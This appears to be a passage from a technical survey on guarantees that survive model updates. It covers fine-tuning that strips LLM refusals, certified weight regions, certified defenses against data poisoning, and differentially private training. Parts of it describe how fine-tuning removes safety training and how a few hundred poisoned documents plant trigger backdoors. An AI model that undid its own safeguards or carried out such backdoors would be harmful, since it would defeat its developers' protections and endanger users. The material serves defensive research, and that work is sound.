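Experiments show that fine-tuning can easily undo the training that makes large language models refuse harmful requests. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) reports tests on Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples designed to remove the safeguards cost less than $0.20 and made it follow almost any harmful instruction. Fine-tuning on ordinary question-and-answer datasets, such as Alpaca and Dolly, also weakened the safeguards, though less.

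Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, repeated the experiment with two small open models, saving 150 fine-tuned versions. For every combination of model and dataset, the share of 440 harmful instructions that the model carried out rose substantially. The size of the rise depended partly on the random seed, and in one case the share ranged from 73% to 82%. When one of the models trained on its own answers to the same questions, it became only slightly less safe, so most of the loss of safety seems to come from the new content rather than from the training process itself.

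Newer models have the same weakness. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on harmless examples from Alpaca. They compared full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, with LoRA, which trains a small addition to the weights. The table shows how often the model gave an unsafe answer to a harmful request.

| Starting model | Method | Before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples |
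|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | Full | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% |
| As released | LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| With about 10,000 extra safety examples | Full | 0% | 59.6% | 67.6% |
| With about 10,000 extra safety examples | LoRA | 0% | 11.0% | 31.2% |

Extra safety training brought the starting rate to zero but did not prevent the collapse. However, after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, just ten safety examples brought the rate back to 0%. Guo and colleagues also copied the final layer's internal values from the safe model into the fine-tuned one as it began its answer. This restored 97% of the original preference for refusing. They conclude that the fine-tuned model still recognizes harmful requests, but its last layers no longer turn that recognition into a refusal. They tested only models with 7 to 8 billion weights and leave open whether the largest models behave the same way.

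The effects of specialized training vary more. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA training on school math problems substantially weakened refusals, though less than training on harmful data did. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that three families of models adapted for medicine were less safe than the models they came from, while one, UltraMedical, was safer.

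If safety occupied its own set of directions in the space of weights, a developer could block changes along those directions and allow all others. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for such directions in five open models by extracting the strongest directions of the difference between a model's weights before and after safety training. They then fine-tuned the safe model on math problems or on harmful answers and kept only the part of the change along those directions. Keeping this part improved math more than keeping the part along random directions when the model was trained on math, and increased harmfulness more when it was trained on harmful answers. When they instead removed these directions from an update trained on both kinds of data, math skill and harmfulness fell together.

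These tests cover only linear directions. Their results are compatible with Guo and colleagues' finding that refusals depend heavily on a few directions in the last layers, because those directions can also matter for other abilities. But the tests don't give developers a simple list of weights to freeze. Proving a guarantee requires defining the property precisely and working out which changes to the weights preserve it.

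### Verifying again with the old proof as a guide

The most direct remedy is to run the verifier on the new weights. If the update was small, the old proof can save much of the work. To prove that f is never negative, the verifier first tried a bound that was too loose and then split on the sign of x₁ − x₂. Suppose an update changes the second output weight from −1 to −1.1. The verifier can skip the failed attempt and start from the same two cases:

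- If x₁ − x₂ is positive or zero, f = 2.1x₂ − 0.1x₁, which is never below −0.1.
- If x₁ − x₂ is negative, f = x₁ + x₂, which is never negative.

The requirement still holds. With a weight of −1.2, the first case becomes 2.2x₂ − 0.2x₁, and the verifier finds the counterexample (1, 0).

Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, built IVAN, a tool that reuses a branch-and-bound proof after a network is updated by storing the original proof's tree of splits. In their worked example, a network with four ReLU nodes needs nine bound calculations, and an updated version needs nine again if the verifier starts from scratch. Starting from the final cases of the old tree reduces this to five. IVAN also removes splits that did little to improve the bounds, which reduces the number to three.

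The old tree affects only where IVAN splits. IVAN recomputes the bounds for the new weights and splits further where necessary, so an unhelpful tree wastes time but cannot produce a false proof. IVAN was on average 2.4 times as fast as verification from scratch on image classifiers for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 3.8 times as fast on the ACAS Xu networks. The largest speedup in the study was 43-fold. Ugare and colleagues also prove that the old and new trees are identical if the changes to the weights are small enough.

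Another technique reuses results from the middle of the network. At some layer, the verifier finds a box of values, called a template, from which the remaining layers always give the right answer. If the values for a later query fall inside the template, the verifier can stop at that layer. This works for related queries on the same network and, in earlier work, for quantized versions of it. The template remains valid after an update that changes only the layers before it, but the verifier has to check it again if later layers change.

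*Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) studies when templates save time across many queries on one network. Suppose 60% of queries match a template after the second of seven layers. Each match saves five layers of work, so the total falls by 0.6 × 5/7, or 43%, before counting the time spent building and searching the templates. If few queries match, that extra time makes verification slower than using no templates.

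Matches are often rare because of ReLU nodes whose input could be either positive or negative. A template must allow for every such node in every query it covers, so when these nodes differ between queries, its bounds become too loose to prove anything. Das and colleagues therefore built a tool that samples a few queries first and drops templates that are unlikely to help. It was on average 1.13 times as fast as the previous way of using templates.

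A verifier cannot reuse some stored results after the weights change. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) records combinations of active and inactive nodes that the verifier has ruled out. These combinations remain impossible when a later query narrows the first one, and reusing the records made verification up to 1.9 times as fast. But new weights could make a ruled-out combination possible.

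Even with these speedups, large language models remain out of reach.

### Approval before the update exists

Verifying a model again can show that an update broke the property, but only after training has finished. Some developers need assurance earlier. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices submit a "predetermined change control plan" for their machine-learning software. The plan describes future changes and how the maker will check them, so the maker can later carry them out without a new application for each. In 2023 the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators published guiding principles for such plans.

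*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) cites the FDA's approach as a use for guarantees made before an update. The paper calls an update procedure safe if the updated model still meets a stated limit on the original task for every new dataset the procedure might receive, including one chosen by an attacker. The limit applies to an average, such as an error rate of at most 10% on data from the original source. The definition does not require the model to learn anything new, so a procedure that never changes the weights is safe if the original model meets the limit.

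To let the weights change without breaking the limit, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues look for an invariant domain, a connected region of weight values that contains the current weights and where the limit holds at every point. Any training method can then be used to update the weights. If the new weights lie outside the region, the procedure replaces them with the nearest point inside, a step called projection.

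In the two-node network, suppose training can change only the second output weight, v. For v below −1, the smallest value of f is at (1, 0), where f = 1 + v. The requirement that f be at least −0.1 therefore holds exactly when v is at least −1.1. If a training step would set v to −1.2, projection sets it to −1.1 instead, which makes f(1, 0) = −0.1. Training can continue on any data, and the requirement will hold after every projected step.

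Now let the first output weight u change too. At (1, 0), f = u + v. If u can fall by a and v can fall by b, the worst value is (1 − a) − (1 + b) = −(a + b), so a + b can be at most 0.1, and letting one weight change more means letting the other change less. If both get the same limit, each can change by up to 0.05, and projection would clip v = −1.2 to −1.05.

### Finding a large box of weights

For real networks, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues give each weight its own lower and upper limit. The resulting region is a box, so projecting onto it only requires clipping each weight separately. They check a box with interval bound propagation, but here the example is fixed and the weights vary. If a weight is between 0.9 and 1.1 and the value it multiplies is between 1.8 and 2.2, the product is between 1.62 and 2.42.

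At the end of the network, every class has a range of possible scores. The method counts an example as correct only if the lowest score of the right class exceeds the highest score of every other class. The share of examples counted as correct is a lower limit on the accuracy of every network in the box. Computing it takes at most about four times as long as running the network normally.

The search for a large box balances its size against the limit on errors:

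1. Start with a box around the current weights.
2. Compute the worst-case performance that the interval bounds allow.
3. If it breaks the limit, raise the penalty for errors. If there is slack, lower the penalty.
4. Adjust the sides of the box by gradient steps that reward size and subtract the penalty, then return to step 2.

Accuracy changes in jumps, so its gradient can't guide the search. The search instead uses the probability that the network assigns to the right class. The final certificate uses the actual accuracy, so its claim about the examples it checked is true even if a poor search produces a small box.

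The largest box is not necessarily the most useful, because the search tends to keep widening the ranges of weights that hardly affect the output, while the weights that the next task needs stay almost fixed. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found that the boxes that worked best for later learning appeared early in the search. They save boxes during the search and project onto the nearest one or the one with the lowest error on the new data.

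### From a sample to the whole source

So far the certificate covers only a finite set of examples, but the definition concerns the average over the source they came from. Hoeffding's inequality extends the certificate to that average. For N independent examples and a chosen failure probability β, the true average accuracy is at most √(ln(1/β)/(2N)) below the measured accuracy, with probability at least 1 − β.

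Suppose every network in a box gets at least 92% of 1,000 examples right. With β = 0.05, the correction is 3.9 percentage points, so the guaranteed accuracy is about 88%. The correction falls to 1.2 points with 10,000 examples and rises to 12 with 100. One sample covers every network in the box because the count uses the worst weights in the box for each example. The sample must exclude examples used in the search for the box, since the box may suit those better than others from the same source.

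The guarantee covers average accuracy, so a classifier with a certified accuracy of 88% could still start to fail on inputs it used to get right. It is also only a partial answer to the medical regulator's question, since a proof that the model keeps its old performance does not show that the update works for new patients.

### What the boxes allowed networks to learn

In one experiment, a small network with two convolutional layers learned the ten MNIST digits in five pairs, one pair after another. Without protection, such a network tends to forget the earlier digits. Every protective method worked well when each test image was labeled with the pair it came from. In the hardest version, the network had to choose among all the digits seen so far. The certified method was competitive there with established methods that have no guarantee, but all of them lost accuracy as the number of pairs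 grew. The certified method has to keep the network's weights inside the overlap of the boxes for all tasks so far, and this overlap can only shrink as tasks are added.

In a separate test of the hardest version, an ordinary box held average accuracy on the second pair to only 20%. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues then used a few examples of the second pair to find the weights that mattered most for it, and froze the other 82.5%. This left more room for the useful weights, as freezing u does for v in the two-node network. Accuracy rose to 73%, although it varied widely between runs. The best result without seeing examples of the next task in advance was 39%.

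Keeping old examples also helps, because the method can then compute a new box around the current weights instead of staying inside the first. In the hardest version, with up to 15,000 stored examples, it outperformed a standard method that also replays old data. Training on two pairs took 43 seconds instead of 16, and 13 of those 43 seconds were spent finding the box.

The larger experiments certified only a small part of the model. For CIFAR-10, the researchers updated only the final classifier of a pre-trained 18-layer network. In all the text experiments, they kept the language models fixed. They used models from five companies, including OpenAI and Alibaba, to turn comments into lists of numbers, which a single linear layer then used to decide whether a comment was hateful. They trained this layer on one dataset, computed a box, and updated the layer on five other datasets. The certified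 accuracy on the original dataset stayed well above trivial levels, sometimes with a small loss of accuracy on the new one. A sentiment classifier that moved from English reviews to other languages gave similar results.

Extending the boxes through a deep network is difficult because interval bounds grow from layer to layer. Suppose each layer has 100 nodes and every weight has size 0.1. An uncertainty of ε in each input to a layer can become 100 × 0.1 × ε = 10ε in each output. After three such layers, it can be 1,000 times as large. The box must therefore restrict the early weights to very narrow ranges. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues acknowledge that in deep enough networks the early layers become effectively "frozen", while the last layers can still change somewhat. In principle, the method can be applied to a network of any size, but for a whole language model the box might be too small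 to allow much learning.

They also suggest that a company could publish a model with a box, so that customers could fine-tune it without losing a certified behavior. The company would need to know that customers had stayed inside the box. *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (2026) offers cryptographic proofs that an update was small, had low rank or changed few weights, without revealing the weights. For the language model GPT-2, a proof covering 73 blocks of weights took about six minutes to produce and 10.5 milliseconds to check. Such a proof limits only the change in the weights, so it would guarantee behavior only if every permitted update also lay inside a certified region. A limit on rank alone cannot ensure this, since a low-rank change can be arbitrarily large.

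### Keeping an agent safe on its old task

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which action to take in each state. Its network, called a policy, gives every action a probability. Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SAFEADAPT*, apply the box method to policies. They assume that an engineer can mark every action that might lead directly to an unsafe state, and that at least one safe action is always available. If the number of states is finite, a program can list every state that has an unsafe action, so the certificate covers all of them with no sampling error.

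The deployed agent always takes its most probable action, so that action must be safe. If a state has n safe actions, it is enough for their total probability to exceed n/(n + 1). The most probable safe action then has a probability above 1/(n + 1), and all the unsafe actions together have less than that. With three safe actions and one unsafe one, a total above 75% for the safe ones is enough. The method requires the total to exceed n/(n + 1) for every network in the box, and it clips the weights to the box after each training step.

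One test used Frozen Lake, a game in which an agent must cross a grid of ice without falling into holes. The agent trained on one 4 × 4 lake and then on another with the holes in different places. Elastic weight consolidation, one of the methods compared, penalizes changes to important weights but provides no guarantee. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| Further training | Old lake: risky states handled safely | Old lake: episodes without a fall | Old lake: goal reached | New lake: goal reached |
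|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 88% | 10% | 0% | 100% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 94% | 60% | 30% | 100% |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% |

A policy that is safe in 88% of risky states can still fail almost every time, because one unsafe choice on its usual path is enough. In a second game, where the agent collects apples and avoids poisoned ones, policies trained with the other two methods also lost some safe choices, but not on the paths they took. SafeAdapt kept all the safe choices and scored as well on the new task as unrestricted training. On an 8 × 8 lake, it remained safe on the old task but did slightly worse on the new one.

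The proof covers only the hazards of the old task, so the agent could still fall into a hole on the new lake. It also requires the agent to take the most probable action every time, since an agent that chose randomly would occasionally pick an unsafe one. The theorem does not guarantee that the box contains a policy that can reach either goal.

### Properties that hold for every weight vector

If the architecture alone guarantees a property, fine-tuning cannot remove it, even if an attacker does the fine-tuning, as long as the architecture stays the same. In the two-node network, it is enough to add a fixed final step that returns max(f, −0.1) instead of f. With the weight −1.2, the network now returns −0.1 at (1, 0), and no choice of weights can produce anything lower. But the network also cannot return lower values on a later task where they would be correct.

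In a monotone network, raising a chosen input never lowers the output. A lender might want this so that a higher income never lowers a credit score. One design allows only positive weights, for example by training a number w and using eʷ as the weight. Raising an input to any ReLU node then never lowers that node's output, so the same is true of the whole network.

This simple design rules out many monotone functions. With positive weights and ReLU, the output's slope can only stay the same or increase as the input grows. The network therefore cannot represent min(x, 1), which rises and then levels off. At the inputs 0, 1 and 2, the correct outputs are 0, 1 and 1, but the network's middle output cannot exceed the average of the other two. The network must be wrong by at least 0.25 at one of these points, however long it trains. A design that can also take minimums avoids this limit.

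Lipschitz-bounded networks limit how fast the output can change as the input changes. If the architecture rescales every layer so that no layer increases the distance between two inputs, the whole network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 for all weights. After fine-tuning, a developer can still use this constant for the robustness certificates described earlier, but must recompute the margins because training changes them.

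The drawback is that a network of this kind cannot have a slope greater than 1. The function f above has a slope of 2 where x₁ is greater than x₂, so the network can represent f/2 but not f. A classifier that uses the sign of the network's score can still give two inputs different labels, however close they are. But if the inputs are 0.2 apart, their scores differ by at most 0.2, so at least one of them has a margin of 0.1 or less.

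Sometimes the subject itself supplies a suitable architecture. Khodagholi, Karimi and Yousefi (2026), in *Certified Comparative Statics for Conservation-Law Equilibrium Layers*, study a layer that models competition for a fixed resource. Let T be the total amount, r the part that remains free, and x the abundance of a competitor that binds some of it. In the simplest case, the layer finds the r that solves

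T = r + x·r/(K + r),

where K is a positive number that training can adjust. If T = 2, K = 1 and x = 2, then r = 1. Raising x to 4.5 lowers r to 0.5. The direction is the same for every positive K, because the right-hand side grows with both x and r, so r must fall when x rises if the total is to stay fixed.

The layer therefore keeps this property throughout training. Khodagholi and colleagues applied it to RNA interference, in which many target sites in a cell compete for a limited supply of a protein complex. The layer predicted the strength of effects as well as an ordinary network of the same size, and it also represented the competition between sites, which the ordinary network could not. But it is suitable only where such a conservation law applies, and it guarantees the direction of an effect but not its size. In one comparison with laboratory measurements, the model predicted 0.71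 where the measured value was 0.5.

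## Proving how far tampered training data can change a model

The boxes of weights in the previous section kept training inside a region the developer chose. Another kind of guarantee leaves training unrestricted and bounds how much tampered data could have changed the model. Data poisoning is tampering with training data to change a model's behavior. Large models are exposed to it because they learn from public web pages that strangers can edit, and from far more text than anyone can check.

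For a training set D, an input x and a number k, the claim is that training on any set that differs from D in at most k examples gives the same answer on x as training on D. This covers every attack of that size, including attacks nobody has invented yet. The claim is useful even if D is already poisoned, because if D differs from the clean set in at most k examples, training on either gives the same answer on x.

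### A vote among separately trained models

In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) split the data into parts, train one model on each part, and return the answer with the most votes. They assign each example to a part with a fixed formula that depends only on the example itself. For images, they add up the pixel values and take the remainder after dividing by the number of parts. Adding or removing an example therefore changes only one part and can affect only one model. If they assigned examples by their position in a list, one inserted example could shift all the later ones into other parts. Levine and Feizi also sort each part and fix the random numbers used in training, so that each model depends only on the data in its part.

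Suppose 50 models vote 40 to 10. In the worst case, each added or removed example switches one model's vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two votes. After 14 changes the vote is 26 to 24, and the winner is still the same. A fifteenth change can produce a tie, so the certified number of changes is 14, or 15 if ties go to the original winner. Altering an example counts as two changes, because the altered version may land in a different part of the training data. The guarantee therefore covers only seven altered examples.

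This proof doesn't use the weights, so it works for networks of any size. But with 50 models it can certify at most 25 changes, and using more models means training each one on less data. The table shows how many changes Levine and Feizi could certify for at least half of the test images.

| Dataset | Examples added or removed | Labels changed |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Over 500 | Over 600 |
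| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 9 | Over 300 |
| German traffic signs | 20 | 176 |

The last column assumes that an attacker can change labels but not images. Every model can then learn from all the images, but it uses only the labels in its own part, so each changed label still affects only one model.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the original voting certificate by using each training example in several models. The original certificate assumes that one tampered example is enough to change a model's vote. For attacks on labels, *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) replaces this assumption with information from inside the models.

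There may be little room to improve these guarantees. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if accurate prediction takes n clean examples, a training set of N examples can tolerate only about N/n poisoned ones, up to a constant factor. Voting can come close to this limit. Splitting the training set into parts of n examples and training a model on each gives N/n accurate models, and an attacker has to corrupt about half of them to change the majority vote. The paper proves the conjecture only in certain cases.

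Voting also protects against backdoors, in which the attacker plants a hidden trigger in the training data and later adds it to an input. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the certificate applies to the input with the trigger in it, provided the trigger would not have fooled models trained on unpoisoned data.

### Following every weight the attacker could reach

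Voting changes how a model is built. Abstract gradient training, which Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, certifies a single model instead. It keeps a lower and an upper limit for every weight. At the start the two are equal, and each training step updates them:

1. Interval bounds give the range of slopes that each example could produce, for all weights within the current limits.
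2. For each weight, the method assumes that the attacker tampers with the k examples that can shift the average slope the most.
3. The highest possible slope sets the new lower limit, and the lowest possible slope sets the new upper limit.

The final box contains the weights that would result from any permitted tampering. If every network in the box gives the same answer on an input, that answer is certified. The proof assumes that the attacker cannot change the starting weights, the order of the examples or the training settings.

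A model with one weight shows why the box grows. It multiplies its input by w, and each of its ten training examples has input 1 and desired output 1. Training starts at w = 0, uses all ten examples at every step, and moves w by a tenth of the slope of the average squared error. The attacker may lower one desired output to any value from 0 to 1.

| Steps | Weights the attacker can really reach | Limits from the method |
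|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 to 0.20 | 0.18 to 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.324 to 0.36 | 0.32 to 0.364 |
| 10 | 0.80 to 0.89 | 0.59 to 1.11 |
| 20 | 0.89 to 0.99 | −0.93 to 2.81 |

In real training, differences in the weight shrink here, because the slope raises a low weight more than a high one. The box doesn't record which slope belongs to which weight, so the method combines the lowest weight with the smallest increase. Each step multiplies the width of the box by 1.2 and adds 0.02 for the new tampering. After 20 steps, the method can't even prove that w is positive.

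The bounds are also looser for larger networks. The method picks the worst examples separately for each weight, whereas a real attacker has to choose one set for all the weights. It also allows k tampered examples in every batch, the group of examples that training uses for one step. Interval bounds widen from layer to layer both when the network computes its output and when training computes the slopes. The guarantees are therefore most useful with large batches and few passes through the data, and weaker for tasks with many classes. If the attacker can insert arbitrary examples, a single one could make a slope arbitrarily large, so training must also cap the slopes.

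In 2024, Sosnin and colleagues tested networks that predict household power consumption, most of them with one hidden layer of 50 nodes. They obtained meaningful bounds on the error even when the attacker could alter every training example by a limited amount. They also fine-tuned the last part of a small retina classifier on a new condition, using batches of 6,000 images, half of which showed that condition. The certified accuracy stayed above the accuracy before fine-tuning until about 600 labels per batch could be wrong, or 20% of the images of that condition. The effect of tampering with the images themselves was harder to bound. With about 500 altered images per batch, the certified accuracy fell below the starting accuracy once each pixel could change by more than 0.02.

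The vote did better than abstract gradient training in every comparison on MNIST with changed labels. But according to *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025), the vote used 3,000 models and took about 20 hours, while the newer method used one model and took a few seconds.

The 2025 paper covers several kinds of tampering in one framework and shows how much interval boxes overestimate the possible change in the weights. The researchers trained a classifier with 10 weights for 14 steps on 128 points, any one of which could have the wrong label. Computing interval bounds took 2.2 seconds and gave ranges for the ten weights whose widths totaled 339.7. An exact optimization took 54 minutes and reduced the total to 15.3. Retraining with each label flipped in turn confirmed that the exact limits could not be tighter.

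### Deletion requests and private answers

The same calculation also applies when people ask a company to remove their data. European law gives them a right to be forgotten, but retraining a model after each request is expensive. Sosnin and colleagues propose computing the box for the removal of up to k examples. If an answer is the same throughout the box, retraining without those examples would not change it, so the company might keep the model online until it has received k requests. Removal gives tighter boxes than other kinds of tampering because it adds nothing new to the data.

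The certificates can also reduce the noise that some systems add to their answers to achieve differential privacy, a formal limit on what the answers reveal about any one person's data. The amount of noise depends on how much one record could change an answer. For a yes-or-no classifier, the cautious assumption is that one record can always flip the answer, which counts as a change of 1. If a certificate shows that the answer stays the same when k records are replaced, the change can be counted as e^(−βk) instead, where β depends on how strict the privacy requirement is. With β = 1/3 and k = 15, this is about 0.007. In tests on artificial data, retina images and film reviews, answers with the reduced noise were nearly as accurate as answers without noise, even when the privacy requirement was up to ten times as strict as the cautious method could handle.

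### Exact answers for very small models

In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) find the true worst case by writing the attacker's choices, every step of gradient descent and the final test as a single optimization problem. They solve it with mixed-integer programming, which handles problems that combine yes-or-no choices, such as whether to tamper with an example, with continuous quantities, such as weights. Every solution the solver finds is a working attack. The solver also proves limits on the damage any allowed attack can do, and these limits serve as certificates. If the best attack found does as much damage as the limit allows, no attack can do more and the certificate is exact.

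The problem includes a copy of the weights for every training step, so it quickly becomes very large. All the models in the experiments have a single linear layer, and the training sets have 80 to 320 examples. On one set of 100 points, the solver could prove within an hour that it had found the best attack only when at most five labels were flipped. There are about 75 million ways to choose five labels out of 100. For six or more, it still gave a valid but possibly loose limit on the attack's effect. Earlier box methods could guarantee only 0% accuracy in all of these experiments, because each example has a large influence in such small training sets.

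### Certificates for generated text

Text is harder to certify than a label, because changing one token affects all the tokens after it. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) have the models vote on each token and continue from the winner. If k changes to the training data cannot alter the first token, every model the attacker has not reached votes on the second token from the same text as it would without the attack. The same argument then applies to each later token. The number of changes certified for the whole response is the smallest number certified for any of its tokens.

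Many changes to a text are harmless, so Ghitu and Wicker also certify that an attacker cannot produce a particular harmful output. Suppose 50 models vote on which tool an AI agent should use. Three harmless tools get 20, 20 and 10 votes, and "delete" gets none. Changing one vote can alter the winner. But changing 13 votes cannot make "delete" win, because the attacker has to take at least seven from each of the two leaders, which leaves the harmless tools with 13, 13 and 10 votes and "delete" with 14.

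In their largest experiment, the researchers divided 50,000 examples of tool use into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of OLMo-2-1B, a model with about a billion weights, on each part. For the median test request, an attacker would have to add or remove at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the system call a different valid tool, which is nearly the highest bound possible with 500 models. The system chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. Running the models one after another on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3 for one model, but running them in parallel on enough processors could avoid the delay.

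Longer responses have weaker guarantees. Ghitu and Wicker also trained three models with 1 to 4 billion weights on people's preferences between responses, splitting the data into 20 parts. The ordinary vote guaranteed the first six tokens on average with one change to the training data, and at most half a token with nine. When the guarantee covered only one specified harmful response per prompt, it lasted 20 to 25 tokens with one change and 8 to 9 with nine.

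These certificates cover only the data used after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns from general text. All 500 tool-calling models start from the same pretrained weights, so a backdoor in those weights could influence every vote.

### How few documents are enough

A small amount of poisoned data is known to work in pretraining. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens. With 250 such documents, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise, but the attack failed with 100.

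The largest models had over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, but this did not protect them. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which could offset the extra clean data. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Further training on clean text gradually weakened a similar backdoor in another model.

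The table sets the certified amounts beside the successful attack on the largest model.

| Model | Result | Examples | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote on MNIST | Certified for half of the test images | Over 500 | 0.8% |
| Vote on CIFAR-10 | Certified for half of the test images | 9 | 0.02% |
| One linear layer, 100 points | Exact worst case | Up to 5 labels | 5% |
| Vote on tool calls, 500 models | Attacker needs at least this many for the median request | 249 | 0.5% |
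| Ordinary pretraining, 13 billion weights | Attack succeeded | 250 | 0.00016% of tokens |

The attack shows that, with ordinary pretraining, no certificate can cover 250 tampered documents on the affected prompts. The attack failed with 100 documents, but that does not prove that every attack with 100 would fail.

To certify a model's output against 250 added documents by voting, a developer would need at least 500 models in complete agreement. Splitting the 260 billion tokens of the largest training set among them would give each model about 520 million, less than a tenth of the smallest training set in the study. Models trained on so little text would perform poorly. With a larger dataset, voting can certify against more added documents, because the data can be split into more parts of the same size. In these experiments, ordinary training did not become more resistant to added documents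 as the dataset grew.

Voting can also help when more data is poisoned than the guarantee covers. A 2026 experiment by Ghitu and Wicker tested only one attack, which poisoned 10% of the preference data so that a trigger made models mention a chosen company, person or topic. The attack raised the rate of such mentions by up to 49 percentage points in single models, but by less than 6 in voting groups of 20 models.

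### Wrong lessons in clean data

A certificate against poisoning compares the model with others trained on slightly different data, and all of them may be wrong. Sosnin and colleagues therefore distinguish "certified stable" answers, which no permitted tampering can change, from "certified correct" answers, which also match a known right answer. In the tool-calling experiment, the system chose the wrong tool for a third of the requests, and a wrong choice can have as high a certificate as a right one.

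A limit on the number of tampered examples also doesn't help when much of the data contains the same mistake. Suppose thousands of untampered records in a company's files contain an outdated refund rule. Each of 500 models learns the rule from its own part of the data, so they all vote for it, and the wrong answer gets the highest certificate the method can give.

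## Training with a privacy guarantee

The certificates against poisoning cover particular answers from models trained on a particular dataset. Differential privacy, which some systems use to protect single answers, can also protect a whole model by limiting how much any one record can influence what a training procedure produces. The guarantee is a theorem about the procedure, so it holds for every training set and any resulting weights.

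### The definition in numbers

Suppose two datasets, D and D′, differ in one record. A procedure M that uses randomness is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set A of possible results,

P(M(D) ∈ A) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ A) + δ.

This is the standard definition, as Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) give it in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*. For example, A could be the set of all models that complete "Her phone number is" with the right digits. Suppose training without the woman's record has a 1% chance of producing such a model. At ε = 2, training with her record has at most a 7.4% chance plus δ, because e² is about 7.39. A 50% chance could rise to about 93%. At ε = 0.1, a 1% chance could rise only to about 1.1%. At ε = 10, the factor is about 22,000, so the formula allows almost any increase.

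The δ allows for rare cases in which the bound of e^ε fails. It should be far smaller than one divided by the number of records. Otherwise a procedure could satisfy the definition and still publish each record in full with probability δ.

Anything computed from the released weights without using the training data again has the same guarantee. Quantizing the weights or fine-tuning them on other data can't weaken it, even if an attacker does the fine-tuning. By contrast, most of the certificates in the earlier sections need to be checked again after such changes.

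### Private gradient descent

Ordinary gradient descent has no such guarantee, because a single unusual example can have a very large gradient (the list of slopes, one for each weight). Private gradient descent changes each training step as follows:

1. Draw a random batch, giving every record the same small chance of being in it.
2. Compute the gradient of each example separately.
3. Clip each gradient. If its length exceeds a fixed limit C, shrink it to length C.
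4. Add up the clipped gradients, then add random noise from a bell curve to every number in the sum.
5. Divide by the expected batch size and change the weights accordingly.

The first training example in this report had a slope of −5 for both weights. That gradient has length √50, or about 7.07, so clipping it to length 1 changes both slopes to about −0.71.

After clipping, one record can shift the sum by at most C. If C is 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 5, the noisy sums with and without the record follow two bell curves whose centers are at most 1 apart. When they are exactly 1 apart, the heights of the curves differ by a factor of e^((2x − 1)/50) at a distance x from the center of the curve without the record, in the direction of the shift. This factor exceeds e only when x is above 25.5. Even with the record present, the probability of that is about 5 in 10 million. If the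 record is in the batch, the step therefore satisfies the definition with ε = 1 and δ = 5 × 10⁻⁷.

Training takes many steps, and the privacy losses accumulate. Adding them would give ε = 100 after 100 such steps, but this overstates the loss. An observer who adds up 100 noisy sums sees the record's contribution up to 100 times, while the combined noise is only 10 times as large as in one step because independent noise partly cancels. Raising the noise per step from 5 to 50 therefore restores the protection of a single step. Random batches help too, since most steps don't use a given record and the observer doesn't know which ones do. A program called a privacy accountant combines these effects into one ε and δ for the whole run.

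The privacy proof doesn't require knowing what algorithm the network has learned. Clipping limits the length of any list of numbers, and the noise hides any shift up to that length. The proof would hold even if the gradients were wrong or meaningless, because the guarantee concerns only how the result depends on the data.

### VaultGemma

*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google language model with a billion weights and calls it the largest open-weight model trained privately from the start. The model's privacy guarantee has ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Sinha still used it as the example of private training at production scale in *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (June 2026).

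The training data contain 13 trillion tokens, or about 12.7 billion sequences of 1,024 tokens. Each of the 100,000 steps used about 518,000 sequences, so a given sequence had a 1 in 24,500 chance of being in any one batch. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.61 times the clipping limit, much less than in the example above. An observer who knew which batch a sequence would be in might well detect it, so the guarantee depends heavily on the random choice of batches.

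Large batches also limit how much the noise harms learning. Noise of this size on each of a billion weights has a total length of about 19,000 times the clipping limit. Dividing by the batch size of 518,000 reduces it to about 0.04 times the limit. Batches this large require a lot of computation, and Google trained the model on 2,048 of its specialized chips.

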